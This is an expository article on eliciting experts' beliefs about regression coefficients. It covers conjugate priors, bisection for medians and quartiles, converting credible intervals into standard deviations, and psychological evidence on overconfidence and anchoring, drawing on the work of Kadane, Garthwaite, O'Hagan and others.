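# Eliciting expert beliefs about regression coefficients: medians, credible intervals and the Kadane and Garthwaite methods

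## Regression, prior distributions and credible intervals

Prior elicitation means questioning an expert so that the answers determine a probability distribution, which a statistician can then combine with data. Regression estimates how strongly each of several factors affects an outcome, so the distribution covers the sizes of those effects. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s. Much of the work on regression comes from Joseph Kadane, Paul Garthwaite, James Dickey and their co-workers, whose first method appeared in 1980.

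The expert mostly gives medians and credible intervals. The median is the value that the unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below. A quantile ("fractile" in older papers) is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 0.5 quantile, and the lower and upper quartiles are the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles. A credible interval is a range that the expert believes contains the unknown value with a stated probability, so the range between the quartiles is a 50% credible interval. Experts can find the median and quartiles by bisection, which means splitting a range into parts that seem equally likely.

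Elicitation is worthwhile when data are scarce and an expert knows a lot. To test a lubricating oil, a laboratory runs an engine for weeks, then dismantles it and measures the rust, wear and deposits. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) puts the cost of each data point at thousands of pounds. Data on how long a tar-macadam road surface lasts may take ten years or more to arrive. A chemist who has spent a career on such products may have most of the available information, but none of it is in a form that a statistical analysis can use.

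### The linear model

The methods start from the linear regression model:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βᵣXᵣ + error

Y is the outcome, such as engine wear, and the X's are the factors that may affect it. Each regression coefficient β is the change in the average outcome when its factor rises by one unit and the other factors stay fixed. X₁ usually equals 1 throughout, which makes β₁ a constant term. The error represents whatever makes two tests under identical conditions give different results. It is normally distributed with mean zero and an error variance σ² that is the same at every setting of the factors.

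In Garthwaite and Dickey's example, an industrial chemist wanted to manufacture a fluoride compound by mixing two gases in a diluent and passing them through a long tube containing a catalyst. The outcome was the percentage yield. The factors were the temperature (350 to 450 °C), the time the gas spent in contact with the catalyst (1 to 10 seconds) and the quantity of each gas. The chemist expected the effects to be linear over those ranges. The linear model therefore has five coefficients, including the constant, and one error variance, and he was unsure of all six.

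An expert's uncertainty about a coefficient differs in kind from his uncertainty about the error. The error changes each time he repeats a run, but the effect of temperature has a single value that he doesn't know. *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a timber company that asks how well a new species would grow on its land. No other site is exactly like this one, so there is no long run of repetitions from which to calculate a frequency, and any probability has to be a personal degree of belief. Most frequentist statisticians refuse to attach probabilities to such quantities. Bayesian statisticians do so routinely, and elicitation makes sense only under their view of probability.

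The prior distribution, or prior, states what the expert believes about β and σ² before the new data come in. The posterior distribution is what results when Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data:

posterior = likelihood × prior ÷ constant

The statistician multiplies the prior probability density of each candidate set of values by its likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if those values were true. The statistician then rescales the products so that the total probability is one.

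### The conjugate prior

A distribution over five coefficients and a variance could have any shape whatever, and an expert can answer only so many questions. Kadane, Garthwaite and Dickey therefore settle the shape in advance and question the expert only about the numbers that complete it, the hyperparameters. The shape is the conjugate prior, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961. "Conjugate" means that updating on data changes the numbers and leaves the form as it was. Two statements define it:

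- σ² has the distribution of wν/χ²ᵥ, where χ²ᵥ is a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom (for whole-number ν, the sum of ν squared standard normal variables, all independent).
- Given σ², the vector β = (β₁, …, βᵣ) has a multivariate normal distribution with mean b and variance matrix σ²U/w.

The best guess of the error variance is w, and ν measures how much information that guess is based on. The vector b contains the best guesses of the coefficients, and the matrix U describes the uncertainty about them. Its diagonal entries concern individual coefficients, and its off-diagonal entries express how beliefs about two coefficients are related. The 1980 paper uses δ instead of ν, and Garthwaite and Dickey use n. In *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, Elfadaly and Garthwaite describe the same distribution for σ² as an inverted gamma with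 parameters ν/2 and νw/2.

The chemist's answers gave w = 23.7 and ν = 5. The square root of w is about 4.9, so yields from runs under identical conditions should vary by roughly five percentage points. With only 5 degrees of freedom, this guess is imprecise, and the formula gives a 50% probability that σ² lies between about 18 and 44. If ν had been 50 with the same w, the interval would run from 21 to 28. Calling w the "best guess" of σ² is slightly inexact because the distribution is skewed. Strictly, 1/w is the mean of 1/σ², and the median of σ² is about 27.

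Because σ² is unknown, the prior for β alone has to average over it. This gives a multivariate t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which is like a normal distribution with heavier tails. The definition divides σ² by w, and σ²/w equals ν/χ²ᵥ, so w drops out and β has location b and squared scale U. An outcome at a design point x (one particular setting of all the factors) also follows a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Its location is x′b, the sum of each factor times its best-guess coefficient, and its squared scale is x′Ux + w. The term x′Ux reflects uncertainty about the coefficients, and w reflects the error. Kadane, Garthwaite and Dickey call the location the centre and the squared scale the spread, because a t-distribution has no variance when ν is 2 or less and no mean when ν is 1 or less.

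For the chemist, b was 8.70 points of yield for each extra percentage point of the first gas, and the matching entry of U was 13.04. The quartiles of a standard t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom are ±0.727, so the 50% credible interval is 8.70 ± 0.727 × √13.04, or about 6.1 to 11.3. The same calculation for temperature gives an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.31 points per degree, so the fitted prior gives a probability of about one in four that heating the gas lowers the yield. It is unclear whether the chemist believed this. When Garthwaite and Dickey explained the hyperparameters to him afterwards, he thought b represented his opinion quite well but could not really comment on the others.

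The main argument for this prior is convenience, since predictive distributions and credible intervals follow from short formulas. Garthwaite and Dickey acknowledge that they do not expect anyone's opinion to match the form exactly. Conjugate families were also once the only ones for which anyone could compute a posterior, but simulation methods have since removed that limit (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005, *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*).

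The form has two drawbacks. If σ² turned out to be four times as large as expected, the variance of every coefficient would have to be four times as large too, and it is hard to see why an expert would believe that. The prior for each coefficient is also smooth and symmetric, with a single peak. Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *Elicitation of Prior Distributions For Variable-Selection Problems in Regression*, describe a case that does not fit this shape, in which a chemical may be a catalyst or may have no effect. Belief about its coefficient has a sharp peak at zero, with most of the remaining probability above zero.

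### Asking about coefficients or about outcomes

Kadane and Wolfson (1998), in *Experiences in Elicitation*, distinguish structural elicitation, where the questions are about β itself, from predictive elicitation, where they are about observable outcomes. An example of a predictive question is what yield the chemist would expect at 400 °C with specified amounts of each gas.

The chemist's prior shows why it is a mistake to ask him for β₁ directly. His best guess of the constant was −60.05, nominally the percentage yield at 0 °C with no contact time and no gas. A yield cannot be negative, and the scale of uncertainty about the constant is the square root of 7317, some 86 points. Yet at 400 °C, with seven seconds of contact and 1% of each gas, the same prior gives even odds that the long-run average yield lies between about 22% and 26%. For a single run, which includes the error term, the interval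 widens to about 20% to 28%. The prior can be this precise at 400 °C because of the off-diagonal entries of U. They imply a correlation of −0.998 between the constant and the temperature coefficient, a figure that an expert would be unlikely to produce if asked for it. The correlation arises because a steeper line through the region the chemist knows has to start lower.

This objection applies less to asking about an ordinary slope. A chemist could well have a view on how much yield an extra 1% of gas adds. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, point out that parameters in physics-based models often have meaning on their own, such as the weight of a star, while those in the social sciences often have meaning only within their model. The case for predictive questions is strongest for constants, variances and correlations, and a regression prior needs all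 of these.

Kadane and Wolfson also drew up five points on which they found most of the statistical literature agreed. Elfadaly (2012), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a doctoral thesis that Garthwaite supervised, lists them, and they come to this:

1. The opinion most worth eliciting is that of experts.
2. Questions should concern observable quantities only, and any conditions attached to a question should be observable as well.
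3. Experts should give quantiles or probabilities. They should not have to estimate variances or other moments, with the possible exception of a mean.
4. The expert should see frequently, during the interview, what the answers so far imply.
5. The expert should answer both without conditions and again on the supposition that certain hypothetical data have come in.

*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) still builds on all five points. The points rest on agreement among statisticians, which is weaker support than an experiment would be. The regression methods also do not follow them strictly. Garthwaite and Dickey ask about the long-run average yield at a design point, which nobody observes exactly, so that the expert does not have to allow for random error. The fifth point asks experts to revise their opinions in response to hypothetical data, but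 psychologists had found that people revise too little, so Garthwaite and Dickey use only one invented observation.

### What there is to elicit

According to Elfadaly, Robert Winkler argued in 1967 that an expert has no built-in "true" prior for an interview to read off. On this view, elicitation helps to "draw out an assessment of a prior distribution from the prior knowledge", and both the person and the technique affect the result.

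Psychological research has mostly supported Winkler. O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that people form probability judgements in response to the questions, and that the context matters a great deal. Anthony O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) gives an example in which people on O'Hagan's training courses gave their probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and more than 2 million. The order of the two questions was random, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The participants were not a random sample, but the pattern held in all ten courses apart from a single reversal in one course. If each person had already had a complete distribution in mind, the order should have made no difference.

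Garthwaite and Dickey similarly found in their interviews that experts often gave asymmetric quartiles but then usually accepted the symmetric ones the computer proposed. Their explanation is that an opinion is somewhat imprecise, so any value within a range could represent it adequately.

Garthwaite and colleagues consider an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. They concede that all checks on a method are indirect, because the only way to find out what someone believes is to use some elicitation method. If Winkler is right, more measurements would not solve the problem, because the expert had no exact distribution in mind before the interview. Elicitation can still aim, more modestly, for a prior that agrees with the laws of probability and whose consequences the expert is willing to accept on reflection.

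Some statisticians treat the prior as one more assumption in a model rather than as a statement of belief. *What is a prior distribution?* (2012), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the example of weighing oneself on a scale accurate to about 0.1 kg, with a prior whose standard deviation is 10,000 kg. Nobody believes such a prior, but it works fine for most purposes. Treating the prior this way is reasonable for the scale, where one reading is enough, but much harder to accept for an engine test that costs thousands of pounds, where the prior may determine much of the answer. O'Hagan and colleagues observe that Bayesian statisticians have used formal elicitation only where prior information is appreciable and data are limited. Even there it is far from routine, which Mikkola and colleagues attribute to a shortage of general methods, of software that fits into ordinary modelling work and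 of convincing success stories.

The main steps in the work on regression were these:

- 1967: Winkler studies how people assess priors and denies that they have a true one to report.
- 1980: Kadane, Dickey, Winkler and two colleagues publish a method that derives the conjugate prior from an expert's predictions.
- 1988: Garthwaite and Dickey have the expert pick the conditions under which she can predict best.
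- 1992: Garthwaite and Dickey extend their method to variables that may have no effect.
- 2005: Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan review methods for eliciting probability distributions of every kind.
- 2013: Garthwaite and colleagues publish a method for generalized linear models, in which a transformation of the average outcome, such as the log-odds of a probability, takes the place of the average itself.

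## Turning a median and an interval into a distribution

Suppose an expert puts the median of an unknown effect at 0.6 and is 50% sure that the effect lies between 0.4 and 0.8. To turn these three numbers into a distribution, a statistician has to choose a shape for the curve and work out how wide to make it.

### Bisection

The expert first names the median. Next, as Elfadaly describes the procedure, she supposes that the true value is above the median and names the upper quartile, the point that the value is then equally likely to be above or below. She finds the lower quartile in the same way, supposing that the value is below the median. These three points divide the range into four parts, each with a probability of 25%.

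In such equal-odds questions, the expert compares two ranges without stating a probability. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), phrases them as bets. For the lower quartile, the facilitator might ask at what value the expert would be equally happy to bet £10 that the truth lies below that value or between it and the median. In the guide's example, an expert estimating a percentage gives a median of 30% and quartiles of 20% and 35%. As a check, he considers whether he finds the range from 20% to 35% as likely as everything outside it.

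People need some practice at giving quartiles. In a 2011 trial, Dstl asked four analysts for the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford, and the analysts struggled at first to understand what lower and upper quartiles were.

For simplicity, the facilitator in the guide asks for the "most likely" value and records it as the median. This is a mistake if the distribution is skewed. Suppose the life of a road surface has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years and quartiles at 7.1 and 14 years. Its most likely life is then 7.8 years.

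O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, starts with a plausible range, outside which the expert would be very surprised to find the true value. The facilitator tests the range by asking her to imagine a report that the value lies just outside it. If she would not suspect the report was wrong, the range is too narrow. Setting the bounds first makes the expert think about extremes before she settles on a median, and O'Hagan expects their opposite pulls on the median to roughly cancel out. The bounds are mostly not used to fit the distribution.

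People judge variability badly, which is a reason not to ask for the standard deviation directly, even though doing so would save arithmetic. Dstl cites experiments in which people looked at samples of numbers and gave lower estimates of the variance when the average was higher. They judged medians well, even in a skewed sample where their estimates of the mean were biased towards the median. This evidence is indirect because the participants had data in front of them, and an expert in an elicitation does not.

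### From the interval to a standard deviation

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.6745 standard deviations either side of the centre, so a 50% interval is 1.349 standard deviations wide. For any central interval,

standard deviation = (upper end − lower end) ÷ 2z

where z is the standard normal quantile at the upper end. The interval from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore gives 0.4 ÷ 1.349 = 0.297. If the expert had meant the same endpoints as a 95% interval, the answer would be 0.102. The stated probability thus matters as much as the endpoints. A normal prior's weight against data is proportional to one over its variance, so a statistician who confused the two would give the expert's opinion more than eight times its proper weight, or less than an eighth.

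| Stated probability | Quantiles at the ends | Width in standard deviations | Standard deviation if the interval is 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.861 | 0.464 |
| 50% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.349 | 0.297 |
| 66% | 0.17 and 0.83 | 1.908 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 0.10 and 0.90 | 2.563 | 0.156 |
| 95% | 0.025 and 0.975 | 3.920 | 0.102 |

The conjugate prior leads to t-distributions, for which the width of a 50% interval is 2qν times the scale, where qν is half the distance between the quartiles of a standard t-distribution. It is 1.000 for ν = 1, 0.816 for ν = 2 and 0.727 for ν = 5, and it falls towards the normal value of 0.6745 as ν grows. (The table in Garthwaite and Dickey has 0.684 for the limit, which looks like a slip, but it changes the scale by less than 1.5%.) With ν = 5, the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 implies a scale of 0.275. The standard deviation is larger, at 0.355, because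 of the heavy tails. For the chemist, who gives even odds that the average yield is between 22% and 26%, the spread is (4 ÷ 1.454)², or 7.57.

For a fixed ν, all these t-distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one curve, so they form a location-scale family, as do the normal distributions. The median and one quartile are enough to determine any member of such a family. *Double- and single-bisection methods for subjective probability assessment in a location-scale family* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1985) compares ways of questioning an expert about these families. If the centre is already known, one bisection is enough. For example, two runs under identical conditions differ by zero on average, so the median size of the difference, which the chemist put at 5 points, is the distance from the centre to a quartile.

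With both quartiles, the statistician can see whether the answers are symmetric. If the median were 0.55 and the quartiles still 0.4 and 0.8, the lower half alone would imply a standard deviation of 0.222 and the upper half 0.371. Kadane and colleagues' 1980 method uses only the median and upper quantiles, which, as Elfadaly notes, can hide an asymmetry. Garthwaite and Dickey use the full distance between the quartiles. They cite a 1989 experiment in which Garthwaite fitted both symmetric and skewed distributions to the same answers. Some of the quartiles were markedly skewed, yet the symmetric fits were slightly more accurate overall under a scoring rule, which grades a distribution against the true value, so some of the asymmetry in people's answers is probably noise.

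Least squares can fit the curve to more answers than it needs. *Prior Elicitation Example*, a teaching script in the statistical language R, uses five experts' opinions on how many hours of television American students watch per week on average. Each expert gives a most likely value (again treated as the median) and an 80% interval. The script regresses the fifteen answers on the matching standard normal quantiles, −1.28, 0 and 1.28, and uses the intercept as the prior mean and the slope as the standard deviation. The slope equals the average width of the five intervals divided by 2.563, so disagreement between the experts does not increase it. Five experts who gave narrow but conflicting intervals would produce a narrow prior, possibly centred on a value that none of them believed.

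### Which interval to ask for

People tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and Elfadaly reports that asking for the 33rd and 67th percentiles reduced this problem. O'Hagan suggested a central 66% interval in 1998, but noted that no choice had been best in every experiment. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* he recommends quartiles or tertiles (the 33rd and 67th percentiles).

He advises against 95% intervals because people do not seem to distinguish "95% sure" from "almost sure". Participants on one of his courses were asked how long a Friday taxi ride to Heathrow might take, given that the usual time was 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were almost sure it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but if an expert would give the same range for 95%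 as for 99%, the statistician cannot know whether to divide its width by 3.92 or by 5.15.

Narrower intervals, however, make the standard deviation more sensitive to errors in the stated width, as follows from the table above. If the expert overstates the width by 0.05, the standard deviation rises by 0.058 with tertiles, by 0.037 with quartiles and by only 0.013 with a 95% interval. Quartiles are a reasonable compromise, since they avoid the far tails without magnifying small errors as much as tertiles do.

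*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, uses the same multipliers to correct for overconfidence. The expert gives a casual interval and assumes it has only a 33% probability of containing the true value. A 33% interval extends 0.43 standard deviations on either side and a 50% interval extends 0.67, so she widens hers by a factor of about 1.5. For a positive quantity, she does this on the log scale. Gelman tried the method on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, and a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 became 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. Gelman sent the idea to Jon Baron, who doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently.

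### Giving the range first and then its probability

The expert can also start with a range and then judge its probability. For example, she might choose 0.4 to 0.8 and say she is 70% sure that the value lies in that range. Then z is 1.036 and the standard deviation is 0.193. In Dstl's version, the facilitator picks the ranges. For example, if the expert gives a plausible range of 100 to 300 units and a median of 160, the facilitator asks for the probability that the value lies between 100 and 140, and between 210 and 300. The expert answers 20% and 10%.

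In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert distributes 10 to 20 chips among them in proportion to their probability. Experts find it easy, but O'Hagan worries that they arrange the chips into a pleasing shape and spread them too evenly over whatever bins they see. He asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as one category gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw it split into two categories gave the pair a total of 10.4%. The sample was again small, but the result fits older findings. When the facilitator picks the ranges, the expert also sees numbers that someone else chose, and these can influence the answers, as the figure of 8 million did in the census question about Muslims.

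### One set of answers, many shapes

A few quantiles never determine a whole curve. Quartiles of 0.4 and 0.8 with a median of 0.6 fit each of these distributions exactly:

| Distribution | 95% interval | Probability that the effect is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.2 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.98 | 0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.297 | 0.02 to 1.18 | 2% |
| t with ν = 5, scale 0.275 | −0.11 to 1.31 | 4% |
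| t with ν = 1, scale 0.2 | −1.94 to 3.14 | 10% |

Depending on which distribution the analyst fits to the expert's answers, the probability that the factor does harm can range from zero to one in ten, and those answers give no basis for choosing between the distributions. In the regression prior, ν controls how heavy the tails are, and it cannot be determined from the median and quartiles of a single quantity.

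Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan addressed this problem in a 2007 paper by treating the expert's density as an unknown function. The statistician starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, and updates it on the quantiles the expert gave. This produces a collection of plausible curves, and the statistician can check whether a conclusion holds across them.

Most practitioners use a simpler method. SHELF, the free software that Dstl uses, fits several standard families by least squares and keeps the best fit. For the expert who answered 20%, 30% and 35%, the best fit was a normal distribution with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11%. Its quartiles are about 21.6% and 36.4%, so it reproduces none of the three answers exactly. The facilitator then shows the expert the 5th and 95th percentiles and asks why the value is unlikely to be more extreme. This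 check could expose a badly wrong shape, since the 5th percentiles of the four distributions above range from −0.66 to 0.24, but it depends on the expert's judgement of tails, which is poor.

### Asking about a coefficient directly

This arithmetic also allows a statistician to ask for the median and quartiles of β itself, but Bedrick and colleagues, quoted by Elfadaly, in 1996 called eliciting prior knowledge about β an "extremely difficult task".

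The size of a coefficient depends on its units, which can make it hard to judge. The chemist's best guess for temperature was 0.155 points of yield per degree Celsius, which is the same as 0.086 per degree Fahrenheit or 15.5 over the whole range from 350 to 450 °C. Few people have a feel for 0.155 points per degree, so the interviewer can ask about the change over a range the expert knows, then divide by the width of that range.

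It is harder to make sure that the expert is thinking of the right effect. A regression coefficient is a partial effect, since the other factors stay fixed. A marginal effect is the overall association between one factor and the outcome, including whatever else tends to change with it. With two factors that move together, the two are related by

marginal slope of X₁ = β₁ + β₂ × (average change in X₂ per unit of X₁)

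Experience often provides the marginal effect, because conditions in a working plant rarely change one at a time. Suppose operators had always added half a percentage point of the second gas with each extra point of the first. Under the chemist's best guesses, yield would then have risen by 8.70 + 0.5 × 5.60 = 11.5 points for each extra point of the first gas. If he reported 11.5 as the coefficient, the model would count part of the second gas's effect twice. The marginal effect can even have the opposite sign from the coefficient. His best guess for contact time was 1.09 points per second, but if the plant had run 10 °C cooler for every extra second of contact, yield would have fallen by 0.46 points per second. Someone who knew only the records could then conclude that longer contact reduced yield.

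A careful facilitator can explain the distinction and name the factors that stay fixed. But even a perfect interval for every coefficient would leave the prior incomplete, because separate intervals don't show how the coefficients vary together. For two coefficients that each have a standard deviation of 0.297, the combined effect of raising both factors by one unit has a standard deviation of 0.42 if the coefficients are independent, 0.59 if their correlation is 1 and zero if it is −1.

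Five coefficients have ten pairwise correlations, and even people with statistical training struggle to estimate one. Dstl suggests asking instead for the probability that both quantities exceed their medians. This probability is 25% if the quantities are independent and can be anything from 0% to 50%. For normal distributions it equals ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the correlation, so an answer of one in three means a correlation of 0.5. The method is too coarse for strong correlations. The −0.998 in the chemist's prior would require an answer of about 1%, while an answer of 2% would imply −0.992. Dstl considers joint questions so hard that it recommends asking only about single quantities for now, which is not an option in regression.

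The ten answers must also be consistent with each other. If one coefficient has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated, because some combination of the three would then have a negative variance. Requiring the correlation matrix to be positive-definite rules this out. An expert who considers the coefficients two at a time cannot easily notice the conflict.

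## How accurate experts' stated intervals are

Dividing the width of a 50% interval by 1.349 gives a sensible standard deviation only if about half of such intervals contain the truth. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how often they do by asking people about quantities whose true values the experimenter could look up or would soon learn. In many experiments, only a quarter to a third of the 50% intervals contained the truth. Weather forecasters mostly did much better, while in one experiment on regression the intervals were too wide.

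### Calibration and scoring rules

An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that half of her 50% intervals contain the true value. She is overconfident if fewer do and underconfident if more do. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the experiments and compared them on two measures. The first is the percentage of true values that fall between the stated quartiles, which should be 50. The second is the "surprise index", the percentage that fall outside the most extreme quantiles the expert gave, which should be 2 if those are the 1% and 99% quantiles.

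It is possible to be well calibrated without being any use. Someone who predicts half of the chemist's yields as "0 to 100%" and the other half as "98 to 99%" will have a hit rate of about 50%. A scoring rule prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 50% interval, one such rule, in which lower scores are better, is

score = width + 4 × (distance from the interval to the truth, if the truth lies outside)

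Suppose an interval's score is its width plus four times the distance by which it misses the result, so lower scores are better. Four runs yield 24%, 31%, 19% and 26%. An expert who says "20 to 28" every time gives an interval that contains two of the results and scores 8, 20, 12 and 8, an average of 12. An expert who always says "23 to 25" gives one that contains a single result and averages 13. An interval of "10 to 40" contains all four results but averages 30.

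With a multiplier of 4, an expert scores best on average by giving her real quartiles. If she raises the upper end by one point, she always loses one point, but she saves four whenever the truth lies further out. Raising it therefore helps on average as long as she thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the truth lies further out, so she should stop at her upper quartile. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

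Short tests measure calibration badly. On 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert could easily be right as few as 6 times or as many as 14. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%. On a 100-item test, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore pool many people's answers, but a few misleading questions can then make everyone miss at once.

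Calibration is even harder to measure in regression. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers an assessor who obeys the laws of probability but does not learn the outcomes as she goes along. For a set of interchangeable events, she should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. The chemist could not regard his predictions as independent, because the average yields at the ten design points all depend on the same five coefficients. If he is wrong about the effect of temperature, several intervals will miss together, so one expert's hit rate on one model is weak evidence about his calibration.

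### Students, forecasters and a cinema expert

In the best-known experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in 1969 questioned Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. The table shows the results for two groups before any training, along with results from other studies reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

| Study | People and task | 50% intervals containing the truth | Truths outside the 1% and 99% quantiles |
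|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Business students, ten questions | 33% | 39% |
| Hession and McCarthy | 37 graduate students, 55 questions | 25% | 47% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding | 22 students, 18 proportions within their own group | 23% | 39% |
| Seaver and colleagues | 7 to 9 students, 20 questions | 42% | 34% |
| Selvidge | Proportions within the participants' own group | 56% | 10% |
| Pratt | One expert, attendance at 175 cinema programmes | 37% | 5% (outside "astonishingly" low and high values) |
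| Murphy and Winkler, first study | Weather forecasters, next day's high temperature | 45% | not asked |
| Murphy and Winkler, second study | The same task | 54% | not asked |
| Peterson and colleagues | Next day's high temperature, 55 forecasts | 51% | not asked |
| Staël von Holstein | 28 participants, temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 27% | 30% |

Studies usually find overconfidence, but the hit rate varies a great deal with the questions. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten questions were about the students themselves, such as what proportion preferred Scotch to bourbon, and 58% of the intervals for those two contained the truth. The 33% in the table comes from 1,670 sets of answers but only ten questions, so a different choice of questions could have changed it considerably.

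Familiarity with the subject seems to matter. In a 1974 experiment, Gordon Pitz asked people for tertiles, so a third of the true values should have fallen in the middle range. The actual share was 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people, which is underconfidence. Information alone is not enough, however. T. A. Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data with each of 14 questions, such as several years of the consumer price index when the question was about its future value. Still, 42% of the true values fell outside their 1% and 99% quantiles. On 11 of the questions, the true value lay between the historical minimum and maximum, so people could have captured it by giving those as their quantiles.

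Stated quantiles are least accurate in the tails. Alpert and Raiffa had asked an earlier set of students for extreme values in four ways. Some gave the 1% and 99% quantiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside them. The figure was 40% for the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, 47% for the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 38% for "astonishingly" low and high values. The students evidently meant much the same thing by all four, which agrees with O'Hagan's later finding for "95% sure" and "almost sure".

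The students' extreme quantiles were worse than they would have been if people had merely understated every width by the same factor. In that case, if errors were normal and 33% of true values fell between the quartiles, about 14% would fall outside the 1% and 99% quantiles, but 39% did. Alpert and Raiffa tried ignoring the stated extremes and calculating them from the quartiles with a beta distribution, for a few students' answers about proportions, and it did not help. Perhaps people's guesses are mostly reasonable but occasionally far off, in which case a smooth curve through the quartiles would miss the extreme cases too.

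The forecasters' temperature intervals are the main exception. Their wider intervals, from the 12.5% to the 87.5% quantile, were also fairly accurate. The temperature fell outside them 27% of the time in Murphy and Winkler's first study and 21% in the second, against an ideal of 25%. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, 51% of the temperatures fell strictly between the quartiles, or 67% if one includes the 16% that fell exactly on a quartile.

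Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the answer the next. Lichtenstein and colleagues considered it unclear whether this feedback explained their accuracy, since the forecasters' training, the instructions and the quantities also differed from those in other experiments. Staël von Holstein's participants also predicted the weather and did badly. Pratt's cinema expert had feedback for more than a year, and the 50% intervals were still too narrow. An industrial chemist knows his subject far better than a student knows almanac facts, but he can rarely compare his intervals with outcomes, so it is hard to say which row of the table his intervals should resemble.

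### Experiments on regression

Almost all of these experiments treated each quantity separately, with no model to connect the answers. Garthwaite (1989), in *Fractile assessments for a linear regression model*, tested people on models with a single factor. The 50% intervals they gave for the outcome at stated values of that factor were too wide. According to Garthwaite and Dickey, the suggested explanation is that using the linear relationship made people's medians more accurate, but they underestimated the improvement and set the quartiles too far apart.

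Suppose an expert's guesses at five equally spaced temperatures have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a straight line is fitted through the guesses, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1.8 points at the middle temperature and 3.1 at the ends. If she takes her medians from the line but sets her quartiles as though each guess stood alone, her interval at the middle temperature will be more than twice as wide as it should be. The gain in accuracy depends on the true relationship being close to linear, because the line would pull her medians away from the truth where the relationship curves.

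Garthwaite also found that opinions about the coefficient were more accurate, according to a scoring rule, when the settings in the questions were a reasonable distance apart. One would expect this, because an error in the difference between two medians changes the slope less when the settings are further apart. An error of 2 points changes the slope by 0.2 points per degree if the settings are 10 °C apart, which is more than the chemist's estimate of 0.155, but by only 0.04 if they are 50 °C apart.

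In 1994 Garthwaite turned to fuller regression priors and had assessors apply a modified form of the 1980 method to four linear models. Garthwaite and O'Hagan (2000) then tested working experts in *Quantifying Expert Opinion in the UK Water Industry*. Thirty-two experts at three water companies gave medians and other quantiles for the cost of refurbishing particular pumping stations and for the length of one class of unrecorded sewer in four towns. They gave both unconditional quantiles and quantiles that assumed some further fact was true. Garthwaite and O'Hagan varied which quantiles they asked for and compared the answers with the actual values.

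Uncertainty about a cost normally grows with the cost, so a statistician may want to predict the width of an expert's interval from the size of the cost. Garthwaite and O'Hagan found that they could model the distance between quantiles more accurately than the standard deviation. This favours working with the expert's quantiles for as long as possible, since a standard deviation also depends on the curve the statistician has fitted.

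### Anchoring and conservatism

Anchoring means starting from an initial number and adjusting too little. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant.

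In an interview by bisection, the expert's own median is the obvious anchor. She moves away from it to find each quartile, and if she doesn't move far enough, the interval is too narrow. Anchoring can also affect her answers after she sees a number on the screen, such as a value the program proposes, or when she is asked to revise an earlier answer.

One prediction of the anchoring explanation has not held up consistently. If the interviewer names a value and asks for the probability that the truth is above it, the natural anchor is 50%, so people should give probabilities too close to 50%. Tversky and Kahneman reported data that fit this. But Pitz's participants were still overconfident on such questions, giving probabilities too far from 50%, and Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that 50% cannot have been their anchor.

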